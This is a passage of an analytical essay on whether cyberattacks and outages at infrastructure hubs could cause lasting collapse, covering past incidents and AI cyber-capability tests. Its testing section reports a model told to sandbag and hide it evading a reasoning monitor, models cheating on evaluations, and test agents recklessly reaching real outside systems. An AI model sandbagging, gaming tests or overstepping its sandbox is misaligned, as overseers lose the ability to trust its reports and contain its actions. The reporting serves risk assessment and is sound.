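The accidents also left most other hubs working. Rogers' engineers used rival networks, and Spain imported electricity. In November 2026, Chase's customers could still read their email. Puerto Rico lost electricity and communications together and took about 11 months to reconnect its last customers. It had help from the mainland, whose own hubs were unaffected. No accident on record shows how long a country would take to recover without such help.

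Even for ordinary accidents, a run of recoveries is weaker evidence than it may seem. If a failure of this kind had a 26 per cent chance of causing a lasting collapse, ten in a row would all end in recovery about 5 per cent of the time. Ruling out a 1 per cent chance with the same confidence would take about 300 recoveries in a row. The world has probably had that many large outages, but most were smaller than these, and an estimate based on them would provide little information about a failure larger than any of them.

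## What deliberate attacks outside open war have done

Outside open war, deliberate attacks on hubs mostly haven't done more harm than accidents of the same kind, even though attackers can choose their moment and obstruct repairs. Either hubs are harder to break than they look, or the people able to break them have held back. These two explanations have very different implications for the risk from AI.

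### Two short blackouts in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian companies. It was the first blackout that investigators publicly blamed on a cyberattack. Everyone had power again within about six hours. By one estimate, the companies failed to deliver 73 megawatt-hours, roughly 0.015 per cent of what Ukraine used in a day. The 2003 blackout in North America, at its full extent, left that much demand unmet every five seconds. A second attack, on 17 December 2016, cut about a fifth of Kyiv's supply for a little over an hour around midnight. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks.

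The outages were short because the hackers had disabled control equipment but left the power lines and transformers intact. Engineers drove to the substations and restored power by hand, which was possible because the grid still had manual switches and staff who knew how to use them. The control centres were still not fully working more than two months after the first attack, and crews were doing part of the centres' work manually. The centres were therefore impaired for more than two hundred times as long as customers were without power.

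Manual operation might not last as long outside Ukraine. *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026) cites a survey in which only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. The figure comes from a report by a coalition of companies that sell protection for operational technology, and "fully" is a demanding standard that Ukraine's crews did not meet either. But a highly automated grid may have fewer people who have run it by hand, so the same attack could cause a longer outage.

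Luck may also have limited the damage. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at the security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that the hackers behind the 2016 attack had meant to cause physical damage, which would have taken much longer to repair, but failed because of their own mistakes.

### Colonial Pipeline

In May 2021 criminals locked some of the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, whose pipeline supplies about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company did not know how far the criminals had got, so it shut the pipeline down for five days, although there was no sign that anyone had tampered with the pumps. It paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and the Justice Department later recovered about half of that. There is no agreed figure for the wider cost.

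Colonial ran one section of the pipeline manually while the rest was down. The pipeline restarted on 12 May, but two days later nearly nine in ten petrol stations in Washington, DC, had no fuel. Drivers who feared a shortage had rushed to fill their tanks, which made it worse. In Rinaldi and colleagues' scheme, this effect of drivers' behaviour on supply is a logical dependency, a kind that most network models leave out. Officials responded by letting lorry drivers work longer hours and relaxing the rules on which ships could carry fuel between American ports.

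### NotPetya and Change Healthcare

Two other attacks are more relevant to the claim about hubs because each harmed thousands of organisations through a single supplier.

NotPetya, the self-spreading malware of June 2017, started from a small Ukrainian company whose accounting program many firms used for their taxes. It made infected computers unusable and demanded a ransom, but paying could not restore the data. In Ukraine it disrupted banks, cash machines, hospitals and government offices, and staff at Chernobyl had to measure radiation by hand. It also spread to multinational companies that did business in Ukraine. The United States and Britain blamed Russia's armed forces, which were probably targeting only Ukraine.

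The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers, which took ten days. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said that staff working without their usual systems had kept the drop in volume to about 20 per cent. The attack still cost Maersk between $250 million and $300 million. Some of the data it needed to rebuild its network survived by luck on a single machine in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the malware could reach it.

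The economists Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva later traced the losses from NotPetya through supply chains and found that damage to the affected firms' customers multiplied the initial fall in profits fourfold. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more. The attack therefore began as a common-cause failure and became a cascade as the affected firms failed to deliver to others. The customers got through partly by borrowing from banks, which outside Ukraine were mostly still working.

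In February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, which passes bills and payments between American doctors, hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. It was handling about 15 billion transactions a year. Its owner, UnitedHealth, disconnected Change's systems on 21 February. Many hospitals could not bill for treatment or get an insurer's approval for it, although they still had their staff, beds and medicines. Some patients had to pay the full price of their medicines or wait for them. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals that March, 94 per cent reported financial harm and 74 per cent reported a direct effect on patient care.

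Most pharmacies could process claims again after about two weeks, and the main payment and billing services began to return in mid-March. Some smaller services did not return until the autumn. UnitedHealth put its own costs for the year at about $3.1 billion, including a ransom of $22 million.

The attack on Change Healthcare is a much better test of a long payment failure than the Bank of England's nine-hour outage in 2014, at least for one industry. Credit kept that industry going. UnitedHealth lent doctors and hospitals about $9 billion, and Medicare advanced them more than $3 billion. In an American Medical Association survey, 55 per cent of respondents said they had used personal money to cover their practice's expenses. These arrangements worked because everyone expected the service to come back and because the lenders could send money through other payment systems. If those systems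 had failed too, the loans would have been blocked.

Change would also have met the two main tests EU supervisors use to identify critical suppliers to banks, because a large part of the industry depended on it and many customers could not quickly move to a rival. This attack and NotPetya both show that a little-known company can be a critical node, though neither came close to causing a lasting collapse.

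Nobody has produced a reliable count of deaths from either attack. Researchers at the University of Minnesota estimated that ransomware attacks on individual US hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. In London, a hospital trust confirmed in 2025 that a 2024 cyberattack on its blood-testing supplier had contributed to a patient's death. As with blackouts, official counts probably miss most such deaths.

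### Volt Typhoon

In February 2024 CISA, the NSA and the FBI, with agencies from four allied countries, said that a group working for the Chinese state had gained access to the networks of US communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The group, which Microsoft had named Volt Typhoon, had been in some of these networks for at least five years. This attack worries American officials more than any other, though it has not yet stopped any services.

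The agencies concluded that the group was placing itself where it could disrupt these services in a major crisis or war with the United States. They based this partly on its choice of organisations and its behaviour inside them, which did not fit ordinary spying. China denies involvement, and its cybersecurity agency has accused the United States of inventing the story.

China may be preparing for a war over Taiwan, in which disrupted ports, telephones and power supplies would slow the movement of American forces. Or it may want to deter the United States from fighting at all. US intelligence agencies combined these explanations in their 2024 threat assessment. They judged that Beijing would consider such attacks if it thought a major conflict was imminent, to hamper American decisions, cause panic and interfere with troop movements.

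Volt Typhoon tried hard to stay hidden, which supports the first reading, because a threat that nobody knows about cannot deter anyone. But *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had made ambiguous remarks about the intrusions at a private meeting in Geneva. The Americans present took these as an admission and a warning about Taiwan. China may have gained the access for use in a war, then found it also useful as a threat once the Americans had discovered it.

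A decision to attack is harder to infer, because armed forces prepare for many wars they never fight. The Straits Times' *Supermarket fridge attack is just the start, says UK cybersecurity chief* (2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying that China "highly likely has the intent" to use AI against critical infrastructure. But *The New York Times* reported in 2019 that the United States had placed code inside Russia's power grid, and Americans would not generally regard that as proof of a plan to cut off Moscow's electricity.

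Lee (2026), the chief executive of Dragos, writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that hostile states are already mapping how industrial systems control physical equipment. Dragos sells protection against this, but the official findings on Volt Typhoon also support the claim. Those findings are good evidence that Chinese planners consider hubs worth years of effort. The planners could still be wrong about what attacking hubs would achieve, as the Air Corps Tactical School was about bombing. Access to a network also falls far short of the ability to keep a country's power off for weeks.

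### Water and power in 2026

In April 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency, the FBI, CISA and the NSA warned that Iran-affiliated hackers were interfering with operational technology at American water and sewage works (EPA, 2026). The agencies reported disrupted operations and financial losses in some cases, according to The Washington Times (2026).

On 26 and 27 July, cyberattacks hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. Vicens (2026), in *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’*, reports that the state knew of no city asking residents to change how they used their water. The attacks resembled earlier ones that officials had attributed to hackers linked to Iran.

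*AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) describes changes in water pressure in some American towns, where officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution. Sabin also cites a report in *The Telegraph* that hackers backed by Iran had shut down a British power plant for four days, with no effect on the national supply. An analyst at the security company Nozomi Networks had "medium confidence" that the same group was behind the British and American attacks.

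The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small and independently run. Thirty systems are less than 0.1 per cent of the total, and one town's waterworks can usually fail without affecting the next town's. Each is vital to its own customers but is not a coordination hub. The national risk comes mainly from what the systems share, such as equipment or a contractor.

On 19 August the NSA (2026) and other agencies issued a further warning that hackers were using AI-generated code to study industrial controllers in the United States and develop ways to attack them. The sectors at risk included energy, water, food and manufacturing. The agencies said attacks could damage equipment and cause safety incidents. A summary by the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance, development and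 testing, not confirmed destruction.

### The supermarket freezers

In October 2026, hackers took control of refrigeration equipment in French shops and turned up the temperature. Prosecutors in Paris counted about 700 victims, according to *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* (Martin, 2026). French police reported fires as well as spoiled food, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Swedish, Belgian supermarket freezers, fridges targeted in cyberattack*.

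A second wave on 2 November hit more than 50 shops in Belgium and others in at least five more countries. Some Swedish freezers heated up to 55°C, and in Ireland 13 shops in one chain threw out chilled and frozen food as a precaution (Cole, 2026, *European countries hit by supermarket freezer cyberattacks*). Shops lost food worth millions of euros. Nobody has claimed responsibility, and Belgium's cybersecurity agency told Martin that investigators might never identify the attackers.

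Most of the response was local and improvised. One Belgian maintenance company sent out technicians at one in the morning. In Athens, a butcher's staff noticed the problem at the start of their shift, and a technician took two hours to regain control. The meat survived, and the shop disconnected its refrigerators from the wireless network, according to ABC News' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026). In Britain, the NCSC spent the night contacting organisations with similar equipment. Reuters' *UK Tackles Fridge and Freezer Vulnerability After Wave of European Hacks* (2026) reports that officials there had a fix by 20 November.

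In these attacks, each shop had its own freezers, and they failed together because they shared a weakness. No hub was involved. The damage spread across a continent but was limited, because a shop with warm freezers does not stop the shop next door from selling food, and deliveries and payments continued. An attacker can therefore get headlines without hitting a hub, but to make failures spread from one organisation to another, they would have to find something those organisations depend on.

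### How much AI contributed

The August warning contains the firmest official claim about AI in attacks on infrastructure. The agencies stated as fact that hackers had used AI-generated code, and said such code was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" (quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware*). They did not say it had caused an outage. Security specialists told Sabin that AI has not fundamentally changed how hackers break into utilities, but that it helps them understand unfamiliar equipment faster.

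The evidence on the freezers is weaker. Belgium's agency did not know whether the attackers had used AI. British officials thought the attackers probably had not needed advanced AI, because the weaknesses were old and already known. Horne expects AI to make such weaknesses much easier to find and exploit on a large scale. Hakmeh (2026) agrees in *Europe faces faster cyberattacks than ever* that AI has made it easier to become an attacker, but says most attacks still rely on familiar weaknesses.

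The best evidence for scepticism comes from Orange Cyberdefense, a French security company that tracks extortion by criminals who steal data to sell it or demand a ransom. It counted 7,500 cases in the first nine months of 2026. In *The AI cyber threat is already here*, a report for the *Financial Times*, Wilson (2026) says that some of the criminals may have used AI tools but that Orange found no case in which AI ran the attack by itself.

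Orange's figures also show little sign of sudden acceleration. Cases grew from about 1,500 in 2020 to 7,100 in 2025, an average of 36 per cent a year. At the pace of the first nine months, 2026 would end with 10,000 cases, 41 per cent more than in 2025. AI might explain the slightly faster growth, but so might many other things.

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, gave Wilson an explanation for the lack of advanced AI attacks. He said criminals mostly use AI to write messages that trick people into giving away their passwords, and they have no reason to pay for anything more advanced while that works.

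Orange's finding is limited as evidence about hubs because it covers extortion, not sabotage, and because an attack can depend heavily on AI without AI running all of it. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a cyberattack in which AI had done roughly 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic could tell because the attackers were using its model. A company that studies the victims sees the damage but often cannot tell whether a person or a program chose each step.

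AI has probably made attacks on infrastructure quicker to prepare, but there is no public evidence that it has made any of them more destructive. AI models' lack of ability does not fully explain this, since one of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in 2026. Criminals may not have access to equally capable models, or may not need them.

### Could the attackers have done worse?

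The harm an attack does depends on what the attackers want as well as what they can do. Criminals who want a ransom need their victims to survive and the police to lose interest. After the Colonial shutdown, the gang responsible said publicly that it wanted money and did not mean to cause problems for society. A government has to consider the risk of retaliation and of wasting a secret method that may work only once. Hutchins suspects that the most capable states are stockpiling such methods, and points out that outsiders see only the ones those states use.

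Some attackers say they held back. In December 2023 a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow disrupted about 70 per cent of Iran's petrol stations. It claimed it had warned the emergency services and spared some stations it could have disabled. Nobody outside the group can check this, and a group that could disable only 70 per cent of the stations would have had good reason to say the same thing.

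A mild record is less reassuring if a capable attacker was likely to hold back. Suppose an analyst initially sees a 50 per cent chance that some hostile state could black out a large country for a week. If such a state would have had a 90 per cent chance of refraining for the past ten years, the absence of an attack lowers the analyst's estimate only to 47 per cent. If the chance of refraining was 20 per cent, the estimate falls to about 17 per cent.

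The most informative attacks are therefore those by people with little reason for restraint. In December 2023, nearly two years into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers knocked out Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, with about 24 million mobile customers. Kyivstar began restoring service the next day and finished in about eight days. In the meantime, many customers bought SIM cards from its rivals. Russia was firing missiles at power stations throughout the war, so it had no obvious reason to spare a telephone company. Hackers loyal to Iran also had less reason than usual to hold back in 2026, the year of the US war against Iran, yet the attacks on water systems caused only limited disruption. Iran may still have feared escalation, and nobody has proved who carried out every attack. But these cases are better evidence that hubs are hard to disable for long than the lack of major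 attacks between countries at peace.

Restraint by attackers could explain any record of attacks, including one in which nobody was able to do worse, so it isn't enough to dismiss this evidence. A claim that attackers are hiding a much greater capability needs separate evidence. Volt Typhoon provides some evidence of access and planning, but none of an ability to stop repairs or prevent people from working manually.

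AI could make past restraint a poorer guide to the future even if it never adds to what the most capable states can do. Those states have had the skill to attack infrastructure for years, but they also have economies and infrastructure of their own to lose. Such attacks require less expertise than they used to, which suggests that AI might give some of that skill to small groups with much less to lose. If it does, the reasons that kept states from launching the most damaging attacks they could may not apply to those groups.

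## What tests of AI models show

If few attacks have done serious damage, the attackers may have been unable to do worse or may have held back. Tests of AI models remove some of that ambiguity, because researchers instruct the model to attack and see how far it gets. But a model that scores well may still be unable to shut down a real service.

### Knowledge, plans and actions

In the simplest tests, a model answers questions that measure its knowledge. In planning tests, it receives a description of a target and must write a complete plan. In action tests, it works in a simulated network, called a cyber range, where its commands take effect and its mistakes slow it down.

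A model may know how control systems work but be unable to plan an attack on one. A plan may also fail in practice because the real network differs from its description or because one step goes wrong. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two simulated networks, called ranges, for testing models. Attacking the simulated office network takes 32 steps, and attacking the simulated industrial control system takes 7. If a model got each step right 95 per cent of the time and couldn't retry, it would complete the 7-step attack about 70 per cent of the time and the 32-step attack about 19 per cent of the time. Models in a range can retry, which helps them a great deal when nobody is watching for failed attempts.

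AISI used to rely more on short hacking puzzles. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI began building cyber ranges because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented defenders' monitoring.

Even a model that completes a cyber range has only reached the end point chosen by the range's designers. The hackers who cut power in Ukraine in 2015 would probably have passed such a test, yet everyone had electricity again within about six hours.

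### The Frenos study

The most detailed published figures on planning come from Frenos, a company that sells security services to industrial operators. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten models, which it did not name. In 2,520 of these tests, a model received information about a possible industrial target and tried to write a complete attack plan.

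Three models succeeded in about 90 per cent of attempts. Three others, which Frenos considered frontier models, succeeded in 17.9 to 31.9 per cent. Among the open-weight models tested, which anyone can download and run, the best foreign model succeeded in 36.2 per cent of attempts and the best American model in 5.2 per cent.

Chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large. If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model made about 250, so a score of 25 per cent would have a margin of error of about 5 points. Oddly, though, three frontier models did worse than one that anybody can download.

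Refusals might explain the low scores in the Frenos study, since developers train their leading models to decline requests like these. On one of OpenAI's multiple-choice tests about biological threats, its GPT-6 Astra model scored 63 per cent, or 90 per cent if refusals count as correct answers. If refusals also lowered the scores in the Frenos study, those scores show that safeguards worked, but not what the models could do without them. Outsiders can't check this without knowing which models Frenos tested.

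Frenos used a fairly simple set-up, and its co-founder Harry Thomas thinks better tools would have helped the models. The company benefits commercially if operators are worried, which is a reason to treat its presentation of the results with caution. A larger limitation is that nobody carried out the plans. The 90 per cent figure is the share of attempts that produced a plan meeting Frenos's criteria, and the share that would have worked on a real site could be far lower.

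### Simulated industrial networks

As of April 2026, no model had completed Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was among those that failed, but AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the model got stuck in the simulation's ordinary computer network and never reached the industrial part.

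AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and the office range in six of ten. With only ten attempts, the true success rate on Cooling Tower could plausibly be anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent. The three successes do show that a model can finish Cooling Tower without human help, which was still in doubt a month earlier.

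The May result is probably out of date too. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Even at the February pace, the length would have more than doubled between May and December. AISI published many posts between June and late October, but none of their summaries mentions a newer result on an industrial range.

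Both ranges are easier than most real targets. The networks are small, the model starts with access to them, and nobody is defending them. AISI adds that a model is not penalised for setting off alerts. AISI does not claim the scores show how models would perform against defended systems, and it is adding active defences to future tests.

Booz Allen, an American consulting firm and defence contractor, tested AI models in an isolated industrial laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved real equipment within minutes. In one scenario, a model that started at the edge of the network reached the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. By comparison, control-room staff in Ohio in 2003 went more than an hour without noticing that their alarm software had failed.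 An operator who relies on people to notice an intrusion may therefore have very little time to stop it.

Booz Allen also sells cybersecurity services. Moving equipment in a laboratory falls far short of keeping a region's power off, because a laboratory has no customers to supply and no neighbouring grid to draw on.

Whether AI gives small groups abilities that only states have had depends on which models those groups can get. Anthropic restricts the less-safeguarded versions of its strongest models to vetted organisations. In July, AISI found that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, an open-weight model could match the May result by about the end of 2026.

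But AISI warned that open-weight models might not repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of a new Chinese model by AISI and its American counterpart, gives one reason for doubt. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on a test of exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder, while the leading American models averaged 76 per cent. Kimi K3 got about halfway through AISI's office range.

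### What the developers test

Developers publish a safety document, called a system card, with each major model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) lists six automated tests of cyber skill, and Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) lists four. The tests mostly measure whether a model can find or exploit software flaws. None simulates an industrial network or a payment system.

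Astra scored 100 per cent on one test, and Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 trials on another. On a newer and harder OpenAI test, Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets, while the company's previous model succeeded against one.

Some of these scores may be too high. OpenAI thinks Astra's perfect result may partly reflect flaws it had read about in training, and AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Scores could also be too low if a model deliberately underperformed. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, and a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of cases. This shows that Astra can hide its abilities when told to, but it doesn't show that Astra does so unprompted.

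OpenAI also had an outside company, Irregular, test the model. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100 per cent on simulated network attacks, up from 94 per cent for its predecessor. It scored 52 per cent on evasion tests, against 51 for the earlier model. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, those with the strongest protection. OpenAI, however, concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems if it had the right tools. The two companies may have used different tools, or meant different things by "hardened".

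For attacks on hubs, the evasion score matters more than the perfect score, because an attacker who wants to keep a service down has to stay inside the network while engineers look for them. Criminals who steal data may need only a few hours there.

In 2026, models being tested at several companies reached real outside systems, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and other disclosures describe. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic attributed its own cases to a misconfigured test environment combined with models that explained away signs that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no single root cause in the models' training.

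These incidents are evidence that success in a simulation can carry over to some real systems. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned exercises, so the incidents are not evidence that they wanted to disrupt anything. The incidents fit the scenario of a reckless agent much better than that of an AI with long-term plans of its own.

### Spread, defence and repair

None of these tests measures whether a model can judge which disruption would spread, which is a different skill from breaking into a network. Hines and colleagues found that a map of a grid's connections is not enough to make that judgment. For payments or cloud services, a model would also have to predict how people would respond.

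An attacker can do widespread damage without being able to judge what will spread, as NotPetya's makers probably did. That skill matters more to someone who wants a particular result, such as a blackout that stops at a border.

A good reason not to publish such a test is that its answer key would list the most damaging failures. Governments may be running such tests in secret, so the lack of public results is weak evidence that nobody has run them.

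It is also unclear whether defenders with equally good models would cancel out the attackers' gain. In April 2026 the security company Simbian tested 11 models on detecting attacks in realistic records of network activity, and none passed, according to Security Today's *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks* (2026). Those models are now old, and Simbian sells AI tools for defenders. Models have done better at finding weaknesses before an attack. In July, AISI described a two-week exercise in which its staff used models to find and fix several real faults in a copy of its own cloud platform.

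If attackers and defenders have equally capable models, either side could have the advantage. Suppose a control system has 20 flaws and each side's model has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one. The defender would find about 18 and miss two. If the attacker's model searched independently, it would probably find both of those. But if both sides used the same model in the same way, the attacker would mostly miss the same flaws, so a defender who searched first would be fairly safe.

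A defender may not be able to repair the flaws it finds. Sabin notes that many operators are short of staff and money, and that testing or upgrading an industrial system can interrupt an essential service. A power company may therefore know about a flaw for months before it can safely fix it. A test between two equal models in a cyber range would not include this delay unless the designers built it in.

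The tests also end when the model reaches its goal, so they don't measure how long restoration would take. This is the most serious omission for the claim about hubs, because outages kill and impoverish people mainly when they last a long time. An attack that moves a switch might earn the same score as one that destroys a transformer, although a crew can reverse the first in an hour and may need months to replace the transformer. Measuring restoration would require engineers who know the equipment, a realistic supply of spare parts, and an opponent that keeps interfering.

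### Testing effort compared with biological weapons

If researchers put less effort into the disruption of critical nodes than into mass-casualty scenarios, the difference should show in what they test. Biological weapons are the natural comparison because they are a standard example of a mass-casualty risk.

Cybersecurity as a whole does not look neglected. OpenAI's card for Astra lists six automated cyber tests and eight current tests of biological and chemical capability, plus two biological and chemical tests that OpenAI is retiring. Outside specialists examined the model in both fields. About a dozen of AISI's posts from 2026 concern cyber capabilities or attacks, and only two are labelled as chemistry and biology. AISI may be keeping more of its biological results private, so its posts are a poor guide to how it divides its work.

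Tests involving hubs are much rarer. The two developers' cards contain no industrial test. AISI has one industrial range and, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, a suite of 95 narrower cyber tasks. The Frenos and Booz Allen studies each add results on industrial equipment. None of these tests targets payment rails, command networks or cloud control planes.

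The biological tests also cover somewhat more of the route to harm than the cyber tests do. One set of OpenAI's questions covers all five stages of creating a biological threat, and others cover practical laboratory problems. Most of the cyber tests stop once the model has exploited a piece of software, before any service is lost. But the biological tests don't measure how far an outbreak would spread.

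Developers can reasonably defend their tests, which measure the general hacking skill that almost any cyberattack on a hub would draw on. OpenAI did not need a simulated power grid to decide that Astra required its strictest protections. But a score on software flaws is much less useful to a grid operator deciding how many days of backup fuel to store, or to a central bank deciding whether to keep a manual way of settling payments.

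Counting tests is also a crude way to measure effort. One of OpenAI's cyber tests has 869 challenges, while one of its biological tests has 60 unpublished questions written with specialists. Spending and staff time would be better measures. By the published counts, hubs have fewer tests than either biological weapons or software flaws, but the numbers are small, a few compared with perhaps a dozen, so one more industrial range would noticeably change the gap.

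## Loss estimates, exercises and forecasts

Tests of AI models usually end once the model reaches its goal, so they don't measure the harm to others that would follow. Insurers and central-bank economists assume that an attack has succeeded and estimate what it would cost. Exercise planners ask officials to respond to a hypothetical attack, and forecasters estimate how soon one might happen. All of them fill gaps in the evidence with assumptions, which often affect the results more than the calculations do.

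### How a loss scenario works

The people who build a loss scenario first pick an event, such as a regional blackout. Then they decide how long it lasts, how much output stops in the meantime, and how quickly service and spending recover. A simple version is

loss = people affected × daily output per person × share of output lost × days

The invented payments case used this formula, with 30 million people each losing $40 of output a day for three days.

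Duration affects the estimated loss most because it can vary most. The share of output lost can't exceed 100 per cent and the number of people affected can't exceed the population, but an outage may last an hour or a year. More elaborate models add supply chains, trade and confidence, but the modellers still usually choose the duration themselves. A large total is therefore an estimate of what a long outage would cost, not evidence that an outage would be long.

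### A blackout in the north-eastern United States

Lloyd's, in *Business Blackout* (2015), described a cyberattack that cuts off electricity to 93 million people in 15 US states and Washington, DC. Lloyd's is a London insurance market, and researchers at the University of Cambridge did the modelling. They calculated three versions:

| Time until 90% of the region has power | Average time without power | Direct loss | Total loss over five years |
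|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 3.8 days | $61 billion | $243 billion |
| 3 weeks | 8.1 days | $130 billion | $544 billion |
| 4 weeks | 13.8 days | $223 billion | $1,024 billion |

The "two-week" blackout lasts less than four days on average, because about half the region has power again within three days. The first two versions damage the same number of generators, so they mostly show the effect of a longer outage. The average time without power is 2.1 times as long in the second, and the total loss is 2.2 times as large. (The researchers also assumed that confidence in the economy would fall twice as far.)

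In all three versions, the direct loss is about $16 billion for each average day without power. That is roughly what the region, with 32 per cent of the US economy, produced in a day. The other three-quarters or so of the total loss is indirect, and much of it falls on firms outside the region or comes after power returns. To estimate it, the researchers assumed that exports from the blacked-out areas would stop and that consumption and labour productivity there would halve. These assumptions aren't far-fetched, but no rich region has had a blackout this long and wide to check them against.

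Even the worst version of the scenario costs only about 1 per cent of what the US economy would produce over the five years. Output returns to its earlier path before the end of the third year, so the scenario doesn't describe a lasting collapse. But the modellers assumed that the repairs would work, so the scenario isn't evidence that they would.

The totals also leave out the value of lives lost, although the scenario describes deaths from heat, accidents and failed medical equipment. The 2003 New York blackout caused about 11 excess deaths per million people in just over a day. At that daily rate, the mildest version of the scenario would kill about 4,000 people. The estimate is crude, and probably too low for the people who wait longest for power, but it suggests that an event described by its cost could also exceed every casualty threshold in American state law.

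Lloyd's calls the scenario "improbable" but judges it plausible enough to fall within the one-in-200-year range that insurers have to be able to survive. Lloyd's could not have calculated this from past attacks, because none had caused losses on anything like this scale. Insurers would pay between $21 billion and $71 billion, less than a tenth of the total losses in each version of the scenario.

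### An attack on payments

The later scenario, from Lloyd's *Counting the economic cost*, does include probabilities. In it, a cyberattack on a major payment system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, or about 3 per cent of one year's world output, with a full recovery by year three. The mildest of three versions costs $2.3 trillion and has a one-in-30 chance of happening in a given year. The worst costs $16 trillion and has a one-in-1,000 chance.

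Lloyd's describes the $3.5 trillion as an average across the three versions, but it must be a weighted average, because a simple one would be almost $7 trillion even if the middle version cost no more than the mildest. Most of the weight must be on the mildest version, presumably because it is the most likely.

One in 30 a year is a high probability for such an event, implying a 29 per cent chance of at least one in a decade. Lloyd's also says that payment companies mostly run their own software, with potentially few shared dependencies, so an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated to spread through the system. According to The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion*, Lloyd's acknowledged that attacks of this kind "have never been seen". Their absence doesn't support the estimate, but it doesn't refute it either, because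 an event with a one-in-30 chance each year has a 36 per cent chance of not happening in 30 years.

Lloyd's has a commercial interest in the scenario, because its market was selling cyber insurance when Lloyd's (2023) announced it, and the scenario's advice to businesses includes buying such insurance. However, an insurer that underestimates a risk and sells too much cover for it may go bankrupt, so not all of its interests favour exaggerating the risk. Since 2023 Lloyd's has required its market's standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function, which suggests that insurers don't trust any estimate of the largest losses enough to cover them.

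### A large bank that cannot pay

*Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) uses confidential records of payments between American banks to model a day when one of the five most active banks can receive payments but not send them. Money would build up at that bank, leaving other banks short.

In the 2021 revision of the study, this leaves about 6 per cent of other institutions impaired, but they hold 38 per cent of the assets, because the largest banks mostly pay each other. *Cyber risk and the US financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), the journal version, puts the share of the network at 31 per cent. An impaired bank ends the day with far less in reserve than usual, but it has not failed and may be able to borrow what it needs. When the economists instead assumed that an attack disabled a technology supplier to several large and medium-sized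 banks, the impaired banks held an average of 60 per cent of assets. That supports the EU's decision to regulate such suppliers directly.

Duration matters even more here than in the blackout scenario. After one day, the other banks are short by $122 billion. By day five, the average shortage is $1 trillion, about eight times as much. The shortage grows because money keeps piling up in the attacked bank and more of the others run short. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025), in *When It Rains, It Pours*, found a similar pattern in data from 2020, where the shortage rose from $160 billion to about $1.5 trillion.

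These shortages can't be compared with Lloyd's totals because they are not lost output. A central bank can lend the missing money if it knows who needs it and its own systems are working. The estimated effect of an attack fell in March 2020, when the Federal Reserve was supplying banks with large amounts of cash for other reasons.

The study estimates that if banks responded by holding on to their money, the payments they didn't make could exceed 2.5 times the country's daily output. That is less than a tenth of an ordinary day's payments, since the network carried more than $3 trillion a day in 2020, dozens of times daily output.

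The economists do not estimate the probability of the attack, as they state explicitly in the 2025 article. They also note that no cyberattack has yet had systemic consequences for American finance. JPMorgan Chase's software bug in November 2026 was an accident at a bank of the relevant size, but it was over within a day, so it did not test what happens by the fifth day.

### The claim that 90 per cent of Americans would die

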